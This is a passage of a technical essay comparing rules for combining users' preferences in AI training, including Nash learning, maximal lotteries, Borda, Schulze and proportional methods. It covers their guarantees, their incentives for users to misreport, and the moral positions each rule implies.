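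B can't beat both A and C by majority vote, whatever the mix of these two kinds of user. With 51 users like Ana, the rule always picks A, and with 49 it always picks C. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) cites this sensitivity to the population as a reason to choose a lottery with the best worst-case guarantee over a range of plausible populations. If the share of users like Ana could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the lottery with the best worst-case margin is a coin toss between A and C, which never picks B, the compromise.

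The penalty for moving away from the reference policy pulls the result toward that policy. If A, B and C are the only responses, the reference policy gives each equally often and τ is 0.1, Nash learning settles on about 58% A, 25% B and 17% C. The penalty can also weaken the lottery's guarantees. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* points out that population consistency and robustness to copies depend on which penalty the developer uses.

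Developers can end up with a majority rule by accident. Ordinary preference training on everyone's comparisons ranks responses roughly by Borda score, which favours B here. But some developers collect several people's judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's answer. Halpern and colleagues note that training then ranks responses by the number of majority comparisons they win, which is the Copeland rule. In this example, keeping only the majority's answers changes the winner from B to A.

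The majority rule avoids the problem of scale only if each user's preference counts as a full vote. If the developer instead estimates win rates from noisy choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula and the rewards in the running example, A still wins. But if we divide the rewards of users like Ana by 10, their choices become nearly random, and C beats every other response. Users with small learned rewards lose influence, as they did with softened quantiles.

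### How much average utility can a rule lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure what a training method can lose by learning only from comparisons. They define its distortion as

highest achievable average utility / average utility of the learned policy,

in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 5 means that users may get only a fifth of what was possible. If training has to stay within some distance of the reference policy, the numerator counts only policies within that distance.

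In the model, every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1. A user prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β is the same for everyone. The comparisons are anonymous, and each user may supply only one. The table shows the bounds for unlimited data and large β.

| Method | No limit on distance from the reference policy | Kept close to the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
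| Standard preference training (RLHF or DPO) | between about β and order β² | at least exponential in β |
| Any method, with one comparison per user | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |

Without a distance limit, standard training picks the Borda winner, so its bounds there are those of the Borda rule. The exact figure for Nash learning is

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

When β is 3, a user with the strongest possible preference picks the better response about 95% of the time. The distortion of Nash learning is then at most 1.66, so users get at least 60% of the best possible average. When β is 10, the bound on distortion rises to 5.

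The loss grows as users become more consistent, because someone who always picks the better response never reveals how much better it is. When users' choices contain no noise, even the best randomised rule can lose a factor of order √m, where m is the number of responses.

The proof for Nash learning is short. The curve σ is not a straight line, but over a limited range of utilities we can bound it by straight lines. This gives

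P(x over y) − 1/2 ≤ β · (L · u(x) − ℓ · u(y)),

where L = 1/4 is the slope of σ at zero and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β is its average slope from 0 to β. Because the right-hand side is linear, the inequality also holds for average utilities and for random policies. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. Putting these two policies into the inequality gives

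0 ≤ L · (average utility of the Nash policy) − ℓ · (highest average utility),

so the distortion is at most L/ℓ, which is the exact figure above. The proof for Borda uses the inequality twice, and its upper bound is the square of this one.

An example with β = 10 shows why no method can do better. In it, 4.8% of users value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining users value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The first group nearly always chooses a, and the second chooses against it only slightly more than half the time, so a wins half its comparisons, as does every other response. The data therefore don't distinguish a from the others, although its average utility is 0.048, about five times their 0.0095.

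The exponential bound for standard training comes from a mismatch between the comparisons and the reference policy. Suppose β is still 10 and nearly everyone values response c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, while two users in 10,000 value b at 1 and the other two responses at 0. If almost all the comparisons involve c, both a and b nearly always lose, but this small group gives b slightly more wins, so the fitted reward is higher for b than for a. This does no harm if the model can learn to give c. But if the model has to stay close to a reference policy that almost never gives c, its responses are mostly limited to a and b, and training favors b, whose average utility is 0.0002, over a, whose average utility is 0.1. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly standard training can do when the compared responses come from the reference policy.

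These results are a good reason to prefer Nash learning to standard training when the data are anonymous and the model of users is right. But they measure loss in units that this model assumes all users share. Giving all users utilities between 0 and 1 and the same β puts them on a common scale, because near-random choices are then always interpreted as weak preferences and never as carelessness. The ratio also needs a meaningful zero, since adding the same constant to all utilities changes it. Average utility and distortion have no definite value unless per-user reward models share a unit, in which case a developer could add the models up without any loss.

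### Finding the equilibrium at inference time

Nash learning normally requires retraining the model. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) instead computes the equilibrium when a prompt arrives. Its first method, Best-of-Nash, draws N responses from an unmodified model and uses a preference model to estimate the win rate for each pair. It then solves a linear program to find the maximal lottery over those responses. This works even with a commercial model whose parameters the developer can't change. With per-user reward models, the win rate could be the share of users whose model scores one response above the other.

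Solving the program is slow when N is large, so the second method, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces it with repeated small updates. Each update raises the probability of responses that do well against the current mixture, and the method returns the average of all the mixtures it goes through.

Hosseini and colleagues measure the remaining error by the duality gap, which is 0 at equilibrium and never more than 1. They prove that the gap is at most 3εC for Best-of-Nash and 5εC for Nash Mirror Descent, where ε is the typical error of the preference model and C measures how well the original model covers the possible responses. No method can improve on either bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They define C as one divided by the probability of the rarest possible response. If that probability is one in a thousand, the Best-of-Nash bound is informative only when ε is below 1/3,000.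 For open-ended text, C is many orders of magnitude larger, so ε would have to be correspondingly smaller.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. On three preference datasets, both methods clearly beat the unmodified model, and on one of them, a set of summaries, they matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model. But neither method can return a response that the original model never produces, so in the 60/40 example they pick A only if it is among the N samples.

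### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind has used a majority method with real groups. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), the Habermas Machine writes a statement that a group with different opinions might endorse. Each member writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements, and a reward model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. Members then rank a few of the winning drafts themselves, criticise the group's choice and receive revised statements.

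The Schulze method resolves cycles without a lottery. It compares chains of majority wins, where a chain's strength is the number of votes behind its weakest win. In the 40/35/25 example, z beats x directly with 60 votes. But x beats y with 65 and y beats z with 75, so the chain from x to z has strength 65. That is more than 60, so x ranks above z and wins overall.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of trained human mediators 56% of the time. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, attribute most of the system's success to the simulated election. That includes both the predicted rankings and the vote, so it doesn't by itself show that the Schulze method is better than other ways of combining the rankings. They explain that the system uses rankings because combining predicted strengths of preference, as an earlier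 version did, assumes that one person's strength of preference can be compared directly with another's and may reward people who exaggerate.

In a group of five with three people like Ana and two like Ben, the Schulze method picks A. Chooi and colleagues therefore call the method "inherently majoritarian" and think it may be the wrong rule for finding common ground. In the 2024 experiments, minority opinions did influence the final statements, and after the round of criticism they counted for more than the minority's share of the group. Chooi and colleagues reply that this result is an average across groups and doesn't guarantee influence to any particular minority.

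DeepMind's researchers chose the Schulze method partly so that similar statements wouldn't split the vote, but this resistance to copies can make matters worse. Chooi and colleagues give an example with 99 neutral statements and one insult to a minority. The proportional veto core lets the minority block the insult. Under the Schulze method, the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it and everyone regards the neutral statements as interchangeable, because those 99 then count as one.

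### Proportional alternatives

Other recent methods give each group a share of the responses roughly in proportion to its size. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) does this with anonymous comparisons, which don't directly show how many users have a given favourite but do put an upper limit on that number. For example, the number of users whose favourite is A can't exceed the number who prefer A to B. The method makes each response's probability proportional to its upper limit.

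In the 60/40 example, the limits are 60% for A, 40% for B, 40% for C and 0 for the other two. They add up to 140%, so the policy divides each by 1.4 and gives A 43% of the time and B and C 29% each. Each group's favourite then gets at least 1/1.4, or 71%, of its proportional share. B gets a share only because the comparisons are consistent with 40 users liking it best. Per-user reward models would show that nobody does, and exact proportionality would then give A 60% of the time and C 40%, the same as random dictatorship.

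In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) let the model offer k responses and the user choose among them. They show that Nash learning may gain almost nothing from the extra responses. In the 60/40 example, Nash learning always gives A, so the extra responses are also A, and a rival that always gives C still wins with the 40 users like Ben.

Their alternative is a game with k + 1 players, each of whom offers one response and wins when a user likes it better than all the others. If everyone uses the same policy, no player can win more than 1/(k + 1) of the time. At equilibrium, no player can do better by switching, so if k responses are sampled from this policy, a user will like at least one of them at least as much as any rival's single response at least k/(k + 1) of the time. That is 67% for two samples and 90% for nine. No method can guarantee more in general, because if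 users rank a very large number of responses completely at random, the rival's response is the best of the k + 1 for one user in k + 1.

In the 60/40 example, a policy that gives A 60% of the time and C 40% does even better. Two samples from it include a response at least as good as any rival for at least 76% of users. The hardest rival to match is B, because users like Ben prefer it to two copies of A and users like Ana prefer it to two copies of C. This approach suits a person choosing among several drafts, but a group that has to adopt a single text still needs a rule for choosing one.

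## What must users reveal, and can they gain by misreporting?

Majority rules and Borda scores need only the share of users who prefer one response to another, so a developer can compute them without knowing who made which comparison. The Nash product needs each user's own gains, so the developer must know which comparisons came from the same person.

Zhong and colleagues show the problem with their example of two equal groups that rank the responses A, B and C in opposite orders, with rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0. If we pool the comparisons, every pair splits evenly. A single reward model then gives all three responses the same reward, and chance decides between them. If we keep the labels and fit one model per group, the product of rewards is 1/4 for B and 0 for A and C. (A coin toss between A and C also scores 1/4, so B's advantage holds only if the policy must give a fixed response.)

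Pooled data can't even show which response is the compromise. Suppose half the users rank the responses B, A, C and the other half rank them C, A, B. Every pair still splits evenly, but A is now in the middle for everyone.

We can tell the two populations apart by asking each person to make both comparisons, A with B and B with C. In the original population, everyone picks B exactly once. In the new one, half the people pick B both times and the other half never pick it.

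An even split might also come from people who have no preference but have to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies when pairwise data can distinguish these hidden ties from lasting differences between people.

### One comparison, three options or two comparisons

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that one comparison per person is too little, however many people take part. They model a person's reward as a weighted sum of a response's features, such as relevance and style. Suppose half the population has the weights θ and the other half has exactly opposite weights, −θ. If t is the gap in reward between two responses for the first half, the share of people who choose the first response is

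½ · σ(t) + ½ · σ(−t) = ½.

This holds for every pair of responses and every θ, so the data can't reveal what people disagree about or how strongly.

Their remedy is to have each person choose among three responses. Suppose the responses are worth 1, 0 and −1 to half the people and −1, 0 and 1 to the rest. If people choose each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, as in the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model, they pick the middle response 24% of the time. If the rewards are 3, 0 and −3 instead, they pick it only 5% of the time, although every pairwise comparison still splits evenly. An earlier theorem from economics shows that such choices identify the whole distribution of weights, given unlimited users, enough variety in the responses and no link between people's tastes and the responses they see. But people would also pick the middle response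 less often if they chose more carefully, so this method doesn't solve the problem of units.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users with three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice between phrases describing a personality. With three phrases to choose from, their method reached 58% accuracy for both opposed types, compared with 52% and 55% when users chose between two. Accuracy for the third type fell from 65% to 63%. Models trained on plentiful data with the true types reached 71% to 77%, so one three-way choice per person made up for only a small part of the missing information.

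Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that two ordinary comparisons per person are also enough. They use weighted features too, and assume that the developer can find pairs of responses that differ in any chosen combination of features. If the developer asks people about random combinations, one answer per person reveals the population's average weights. Two answers from the same person also reveal which weights tend to go together, which is enough to reconstruct the full distribution. A single question about whether someone strongly prefers a response works too, for almost any definition of "strongly".

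The result for averages seems to conflict with the survey by Halpern and colleagues, which shows that one comparison per person generally can't identify the response with the highest average utility. The results differ because Ge and colleagues give every person's list of weights the same length, which fixes the users' scales by assuming that everyone cares equally overall. This assumption is harmless for the Nash product as long as we measure gains from an actual baseline response, because lengthening Ben's weights multiplies all his gains by the same number.

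Identifying the distribution in principle is much easier than estimating it. Moments, which are averages of products of the weights, are one way to describe a distribution. With d features, the number of people needed to estimate the fourth moment grows roughly as d² if each person answers four questions. If each person answers only two, the bound that Ge and colleagues prove grows as (d + 1)¹⁴. For ten features, ignoring other factors, this is 100 people with four questions each and about 4 × 10¹⁴ with two. A better method might need fewer people, but asking each person a few more questions seems sensible.

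The Nash product also needs more moments when some users gain very little. Ge and colleagues approximate the average logarithm of users' gains from the first k moments, with an error of at most

(√ρ − 1)/(k + 1) · (1 − 2/(√ρ + 1))^k,

where ρ is the largest possible gain divided by the smallest. (The theorem states this ratio upside down, but the proof requires it this way round.) With four moments, the error is at most 0.0025 if gains differ by a factor of up to 4. If they differ by a factor of up to 100, the error can reach 0.81, which means that the geometric mean of the gains could be wrong by a factor of 2.2.

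### The pessimistic Nash algorithm

Zhong and colleagues assume that the developer knows who made each comparison, and ask how to choose a policy when the data are limited. A "party" in their model is one person or a group with a common set of preferences. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. It fits all the parties' reward models together. Each party has its own weights on d features, but these weights combine a much smaller number r of shared taste dimensions. Everyone's comparisons help to find the shared dimensions, and each party's own comparisons determine where that party stands on them.
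2. It draws a confidence set around each party's estimated weights, containing all the weights that the data leave plausible.
3. It scores each policy by the lowest Nash product that any plausible weights would give, and picks the policy with the highest score.

The last step makes the algorithm pessimistic. A policy can't win because of a high estimated reward that few comparisons support.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's Nash welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

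C* · √[ (1/n) · (r² + d·r²·log d / M + log(M/δ)) ].

Here n is the number of comparisons per party and M is the number of parties. C* is large when the comparisons provide little information about the kind of response the best policy gives. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound.

The middle term shrinks as more parties join, which is the benefit of learning together. With 1,000 features, 5 taste dimensions, 10,000 parties and δ = 0.05, the expression in round brackets is about 54. If each party's rewards were learned separately, the corresponding number would be about 1,000. No method can reduce the worst-case error below order C* · √(r/n), so it may still be possible to reduce the algorithm's error by a factor of about √r.

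However, the theorem requires the number of comparisons from each party, n, to be much larger than the number of features, d. With 1,000 features, each party would have to supply many thousands of comparisons. Large groups could do this but individuals could not, so the bound is of little use for a model with thousands of separate users.

Zhong and colleagues also ran a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters with different tastes. Half the parties in each cluster supplied twice as many comparisons as the others. The joint method came closer to the best Nash welfare than fitting each party separately, though separate fitting improved as the data grew. Pooling everyone's comparisons fell far short of the best Nash welfare at every sample size, even when each party had equal total weight. The shortfall therefore comes from discarding the labels that show which party made each comparison,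 not from unequal participation. The simulation was built to satisfy the method's assumptions, so it illustrates the theory but doesn't test whether real users share a few taste dimensions.

### Errors in small gains

Because the Nash rule adds up the logarithms of users' gains, a small error e in the estimate of one user's gain changes that user's term by approximately

e / (Vᵢ − dᵢ).

The same error therefore matters more when the true gain is small. Suppose Ben's reward model overrates the baseline by 0.5. If the baseline is a refusal, his estimated gain from B falls from 4 to 3.5, and the rule still picks B. If the baseline is the usual answer E, his estimated gain from B falls from 1 to 0.5, and the share of C in the best policy rises from 35% to 47.5%.

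The algorithm of Zhong and colleagues limits this effect by adding a constant to every reward, which keeps all values well above zero. With an actual baseline, values can be close to zero. If the baseline is a good current model, everyone has only a little to gain, so the reward models must be much more accurate than if the baseline is a refusal.

Pessimism can also shift weight towards the users the developer knows least about. Suppose Ben has made so few comparisons that his gains over a refusal could all be 2 lower than estimated, which would make them 0 for A, 2 for B and 4 for C. The worst-case product is then highest with 80% B and 20% C instead of B alone, because Ben's lower apparent gains give him more weight.

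### What each rule needs

| Rule | Information about users | Labels showing who answered? | What else the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | Each user's gains, in that user's own units | Yes | A baseline |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | The same | Yes | A baseline and each user's best policy |
| Votes over whole policies | Each user's values for policies | Yes | A way to draw random policies |
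| Sum of quantile rewards | Each user's ranking of responses | Yes, if computed from per-user models | A reference distribution |
| Borda score | Win rates against random alternatives | No | A reference distribution |
| Maximal lottery | Win rates for every pair | No | A list of responses |

Rules that don't need labels, such as Borda and majority comparisons, can't benefit from them either. In both populations with evenly split pairs, these two rules leave A, B and C tied, even though each population has a clear compromise.

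Labels can still help a majority rule count people equally. Zhong and colleagues describe a second algorithm that computes the majority margins within each party and averages them across parties, so a party that supplies more comparisons gets no extra votes. The algorithm then finds a cautious version of the maximal lottery. Its error bound grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, so the method suits a short list of responses better than open-ended text.

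### Claiming a better baseline

All these results assume that people answer honestly. Under the plain sum, Ben would gain by tripling his rewards, which he could do in practice by answering comparisons more consistently. Scale-invariant rules remove that incentive but leave other incentives to misreport.

Under the Nash rule with a refusal as the baseline, Ben's best lie is about the refusal. It is worth 0 to him, but suppose he claims that it is worth 5.2. His apparent gains from B and C are then −1.2 and 0.8. If the policy gives C with probability q and B otherwise, the product is

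(7 − 5q)(−1.2 + 2q),

which is largest at q = 1. Ben gets his favourite response every time, worth 6 to him instead of 4. To make this claim through comparisons, he would choose a refusal over B about 77% of the time, and C over a refusal about 69% of the time.

Ana can do the same. If Ben is honest and she claims that a refusal is worth 7 to her, the rule always picks A. The table lists the true values, Ana's first and then Ben's.

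| | Ben is honest | Ben claims 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is honest | 7, 4 | 2, 6 |
| Ana claims 7 | 10, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both users lie, no policy appears to benefit both, so the model refuses and they get nothing. Each wants to be the only one who lies, as in the game of chicken.

Ben can also gain by misreporting under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If he claims that a refusal is worth 3, the true value he gets rises from 4.08 to 4.63. Using the current model as the baseline doesn't prevent this, because the developer still relies on Ben to report that model's value to him.

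One user who falsely claims to prefer a refusal to every other response gets the veto that Cal had in the earlier example, no matter how many others want an answer. Under Borda, by contrast, a single user among n can change a response's average score by at most 1/n.

### Pretending to be bold

Under the Nash rule, people can also gain by hiding their caution. In the earlier example, Ben's true rewards were the square roots of those in the table, and when he reported them honestly he got a mixture of A and B worth about 1.68 to him. If he reports the rewards in the table instead, he gets B every time, which is worth 2 to him.

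A simple division problem shows the general effect. Ana gets a share x of some money and Ben gets the rest. Their gains are xᵃ and (1 − x)ᵇ, where a smaller exponent means more caution. The product is largest at

x = a / (a + b).

If both exponents are 1/2, each person gets half. If Ben claims an exponent of 1, meaning he is indifferent to risk, he gets two-thirds. Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed in 1979 that claiming 1 is each person's best report whatever the other does, provided that nobody can claim to enjoy risk. If both do so, they again get equal shares. Joel Sobel extended the analysis to several goods in 1981.

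### Burying the compromise

A user can also lie by ranking a rival response lower than they really do, which voting theorists call burying. Under Borda, B and C tie with 6 points each when Ana and Ben are honest. If Ben moves B below E, B loses a point and C wins. In pooled preference data, he only has to choose E whenever he sees it next to B.

Ana can respond by moving C below E. If both users do this, A, B, C and E tie with 5 points each, so the model may give E even though both users prefer B to E.

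Range normalisation is also easy to manipulate. If everyone reports honestly, B wins with 1.37 points. If Ben claims that A and B are as bad for him as a refusal, C wins with 1.2 points against 1.0 for A and 0.7 for B.

Understating B's value doesn't help Ben under the Nash rule with an honest refusal baseline. If he reports any value from 3.5 to 4, the rule still picks B. If he reports less than 3.5, B looks worse than a mixture of A and C, so the rule switches to that mixture. For example, if he reports 3, the rule gives A 62.5% of the time and C 37.5%, which lowers Ben's true value from 4 to 3.5.

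Under the max-quantile rule, a small lie of this kind works. If Ben claims that B is worth 3.6, the share of C rises from about 10% to 16%, and his true value rises from 4.21 to 4.32. But to know how large a lie would still help him, he has to know Ana's rewards and all the responses the developer counts.

Under majority rules, lying sometimes can't change the result. With 60 users like Ana and 40 like Ben, A wins every comparison whatever the 40 say. But voters can gain by lying when there is a cycle. In the example with 40, 35 and 25 voters, the maximal lottery picks x half the time. If the 35 voters who rank y first and x last pretend to prefer z to y, z beats both other options and wins for certain, so these voters avoid a 50% chance of their worst option. This takes coordination, because at least 26 of them must lie.

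### Taking the median, or watching what people do

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2025) look for a method under which honesty is each person's best strategy. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the paper shows pluralistic training methods, including their own pessimistic Nash rule, don't generally have this property.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an alternative that estimates each person's weights on the features, takes the median weight for each feature separately, and optimises the policy for those medians, with the same kind of caution about uncertain estimates. Suppose three people's weights on brevity are −2, −1 and 3. The median is −1, so the model should be less brief. The third person can report 300 instead of 3 without changing the median, and reporting a weight below −1 would move it further away from what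 they want. If the rule used the average instead, reporting 300 would raise it from 0 to 99.

The proof that honesty is optimal assumes that a developer can see people's reported weights directly, but a developer has to estimate them from comparisons. The sign of each median determines what the model should do only if the model can adjust each feature independently. If it has to trade one feature against another, the sizes of the medians also matter, and these still depend on people's units. Kleine Buening and colleagues also find a trade-off between honest reporting and collective welfare. The brevity example helps show why, because the median would stay at −1 even if the third person truly had 300 times as much at stake.

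Users must give up more to lie when developers learn rewards from their behaviour instead of asking them. To convince a developer that a refusal is worth 5.2 to him, Ben would have to turn down answers like B in everyday use, losing 4 each time. But the lie gains him 2 on every later prompt of this kind, so two such prompts make up for one faked rejection. If the developer collects data for a month and then uses the model for a year, Ben can still gain by faking. Much of the behaviour developers observe is also easy to fake. Users lose nothing by giving a thumbs-down after they have read the answer, and paid annotators never have to use the policy that their choices produce.

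## What moral position does each rule take?

Even a rule that never compares users' units trades one user's reward against another's at some rate, because when policies can randomise, every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of the users' values.

The proof is short. Let v* be the list of users' values under an efficient policy, and let t stand for any list that is higher than v* for every user. No such t is available, because v* is efficient. The available lists form a convex set, and so do the lists t. A flat boundary separates any two convex sets that don't overlap, so there are weights wᵢ, not all zero, such that

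Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ ≤ Σᵢ wᵢtᵢ

for every available list v and every t. No weight is negative, since raising that user's value in t far enough would then break the inequality. And because t can be as close to v* as we like, Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ is never larger than Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ*.

In the running example, Ana loses 3 and Ben gains 2 in moving from A to B, so every mixture of A and B maximises Ana's value plus 1.5 times Ben's. Ana loses 5 and Ben gains 2 in moving from B to C, so every mixture of B and C maximises Ana's value plus 2.5 times Ben's. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, at 96% B and 4% C, therefore gives Ben's value 2.5 times the weight of Ana's. A coin toss between A and C does not maximise any weighted sum, because B improves on it.

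In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a related theorem about groups that choose between lotteries as consistently as a rational individual would. According to Diffractor's summary in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, if such a group prefers whatever all its members prefer, its utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. *The Sign Estimator* appeals to this kind of result to justify adding up users' utilities, but notes that its own utilities are for definite outcomes, not lotteries. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights.

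The Nash product doesn't meet Harsanyi's condition. Suppose one response is worth 9 to Ana and 0 to Ben, and another is worth 0 to Ana and 1 to Ben. The product is 0 for either response but 2.25 for a coin toss between them, and an individual who maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a lottery to all of its possible outcomes. Unlike Harsanyi's fixed weights, the Nash rule's weights change with the available options.

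*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* calls utilities comparable if some way of changing outcomes raises everyone's utility by the same amount. It shows that Harsanyi's sum, the sum of range-normalised rewards and the Nash product all add up comparable utilities and differ only in the common unit. The moral question is therefore which unit to treat as equal for everyone. The Nash product adds logarithms, so its unit is a percentage gain over the baseline. If the population is diverse enough, every permissible sum is one of these three or a simple combination of them.

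### What each rule treats as equal

Under the Nash product, a 10% gain for one user counts as much as a 10% gain for another. The rule is only as fair as its baseline. Chen and Hooker point out that even perfectly rational bargaining can end in an unfair outcome if it starts from an unfair position.

Elokda and colleagues object to the Nash product often being described as a compromise between efficiency and equality, because trading one against the other already assumes that we can compare people's rewards. Rachmilevitch (2023), in *The Nash bargaining solution*, proposes a test for whether a Nash outcome is closer to maximising the sum or to equalising utilities, and this test has the same problem. Its result depends on whether a ratio of the two people's utilities is above or below 1, and rescaling one person's rewards can change that.

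The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution treats each user's best possible outcome as a claim and satisfies the same fraction of every claim. A user whose wishes require large sacrifices from others gets the same fraction as a user who is easy to please. Chen and Hooker connect the solution with the contractarian ethics of David Gauthier, which derives morality from what self-interested people could agree to.

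Borda scores and quantiles give users equal influence and favour broadly acceptable responses, even bland ones. The veto core protects groups, in proportion to their size, from the responses they like least. Majority rules favour the response that the larger group prefers in each comparison.

| Rule | What replaces the common scale | What it ignores | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | Percentage gains over a baseline | How one user's total gain compares with another's | Users with a good baseline |
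| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | Fractions of each user's largest possible gain | How many users are on each side | Very small groups |
| Quantile rewards and Borda scores | A response's position among reference responses | How much each user has at stake | Users whose favourites are acceptable to others |
| Veto core | Group size and the share of alternatives a group prefers | How badly a group too small to block would suffer | Groups just large enough to block |
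| Majority rules | The number of users on each side | How much either side gains or loses | The larger side |
| Random dictatorship | An equal chance of deciding | Everything except each user's favourite | Users with unusual favourites |

These positions are easier to judge when the rules have to deal with awkward users.

### A user who barely minds

*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) gives an example that we can restate with two responses. Response X is worth 1 to Ana and 0 to Ben, and response Y is worth 0.99 to Ana and 1 to Ben. It seems obvious that the model should give Y.

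If the baseline is a refusal worth 0 to both users, the Nash rule always gives Y, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Y 99% of the time. If the baseline is each user's worse response, both rules choose between X and Y with equal probability, however slight Ana's preference is. When X and Y are the only responses considered, the max-quantile rule and the veto core also lead to a coin toss, and Borda scores and majority comparisons give a tie. Ana's near-indifference shows only when X and Y are compared with the refusal, because she then gains almost as much from Y as from X.

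Even then, we have only compared Ana's preference for X with her own gain over a refusal. Suppose she has so much at stake that X is worth 1,000 to her and Y 990, in the same units as Ben's rewards. The Nash rule still chooses Y over X, even though Ana loses 10 and Ben gains 1.

Elokda and colleagues acknowledge that in one-off decisions the Nash product ignores many such differences and often allocates things at random. They recommend it for repeated decisions, where the rule can compare each user's stakes from one day to the next. In one of their examples, two drivers have the same average urgency, but one is often in a hurry and the other rarely is. The rule gives the second driver priority on their few urgent days, because those days matter more relative to that driver's other days.

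### A user whom the current model already favours

Suppose the current model gives C 90% of the time and A 10%, which is worth 2.8 to Ana and 5.6 to Ben. With this model as the baseline, the Nash rule gives B 18% of the time and C 82%, which is worth 2.9 to Ana and 5.64 to Ben. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is worth 2.98 to Ana and 5.61 to Ben. Using the current model as the baseline therefore makes Ben's early advantage nearly permanent, whereas with a refusal as the baseline, the Nash rule would have given Ana 7 and Ben 4.

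This is defensible if Ben has come to rely on the current model, or if that model resulted from an earlier choice that was fair to Ana. It's much harder to defend if the developer simply collected more feedback from people like Ben. Elokda and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring gains from a benchmark in which everyone is worst off. For priority lanes on a motorway, the benchmark could be a road with no priority lanes.

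Majority comparisons, and Borda scores against a fixed list of responses, don't depend on the current model. So they don't entrench Ben's advantage, but they also give no weight to his losing what he has come to expect.

### A small minority

Suppose most users are like Ana and a minority are like Ben. If the minority is tiny, A seems the natural choice. The table shows how large the minority must be before each rule stops giving A every time.

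| Rule | Share of users like Ben needed | New choice just above that share |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, refusal baseline | Any | 96% B, 4% C |
| Max-quantile | Any | 90% B, 10% C |
| Random dictatorship | Any | C in proportion to the minority's size |
| Veto core over policies | 11% | Depends on the order of vetoes |
| Nash product, refusal baseline | 23% | A with a little B |
| Borda score | 33% | B |
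| Majority rule | 50% | C |

The Nash threshold comes from comparing percentage changes in users' gains. Moving from A to B reduces the gain of users like Ana by 30% and doubles the gain of users like Ben. If users like Ben are a minority with share s, the rule starts to include B when s × 100% is more than (1 − s) × 30%, which is when s is more than 3/13. The veto threshold is 11% because, for users like Ben, A is at least as good as only 11% of all policies.

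None of these thresholds depends on anyone's units, yet they range from a single person to half the population. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, one user like Ben among a million would raise his own value from 2 to 4.08 and lower everybody else's from 10 to 6.8. That seems excessive to anyone who thinks the number of people affected should matter. At the other extreme, the majority rule gives a 49% minority no influence.

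### A user who wants another user to lose

Suppose a third user, Dee, cares only about making things worse for Ana. Dee's reward for each response is minus Ana's, so Dee likes a refusal most and A least. There is again one user of each kind.

| Rule | Choice without Dee | Choice with Dee | Value to Ana with Dee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, refusal baseline | B | Always a refusal | 0 |
| Nash, each user's worst response as baseline | B | 41% B, 59% C | 4.1 |
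| Kalai–Smorodinsky, same baseline | 96% B, 4% C | 60% B, 40% C | 5 |
| Borda score | B and C tie | C | 2 |
| Majority rule | A, B and C tie | C | 2 |
| Random dictatorship | A or C | A, C or a refusal, equally often | 4 |

Every rule gives weight to Dee's spite. The Nash rule with a refusal baseline does worst, because it gives Dee the same veto Cal had. The plain sum is no better, because Dee's rewards cancel Ana's exactly and the sum picks Ben's favourite. If Ana and Dee were the only users, no change could benefit both, so their rewards could have no common unit under the definition in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*.

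Harsanyi argued in 1977 that a utilitarian should not count preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. A developer could filter out such preferences before using any of these rules, but comparisons show only which response a user chose. Someone who prefers a response because it insults a neighbour may make the same choices as someone who likes its jokes, so the developer would also need information about users' reasons.

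### Should developers compare users after all?

None of these rules takes into account who has more at stake, though people often do so in ordinary life. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. Voters and officials make similar comparisons when they decide who should receive public help.

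Harsanyi's explanation of how such judgments are possible starts from the idea that people's tastes differ for reasons. If Rᵢ describes everything about person i that shapes their tastes, such as genes, education and experience, then the utility that i gets from resources A is

Uᵢ(A) = V(A, Rᵢ),

where V expresses psychological laws that are the same for everyone. We know V only roughly, so we'll make mistakes. But a judgment that can be mistaken is not meaningless, and Harsanyi thinks that philosophers and economists influenced by logical positivism, the view that only verifiable statements have meaning, greatly exaggerated the difficulty.

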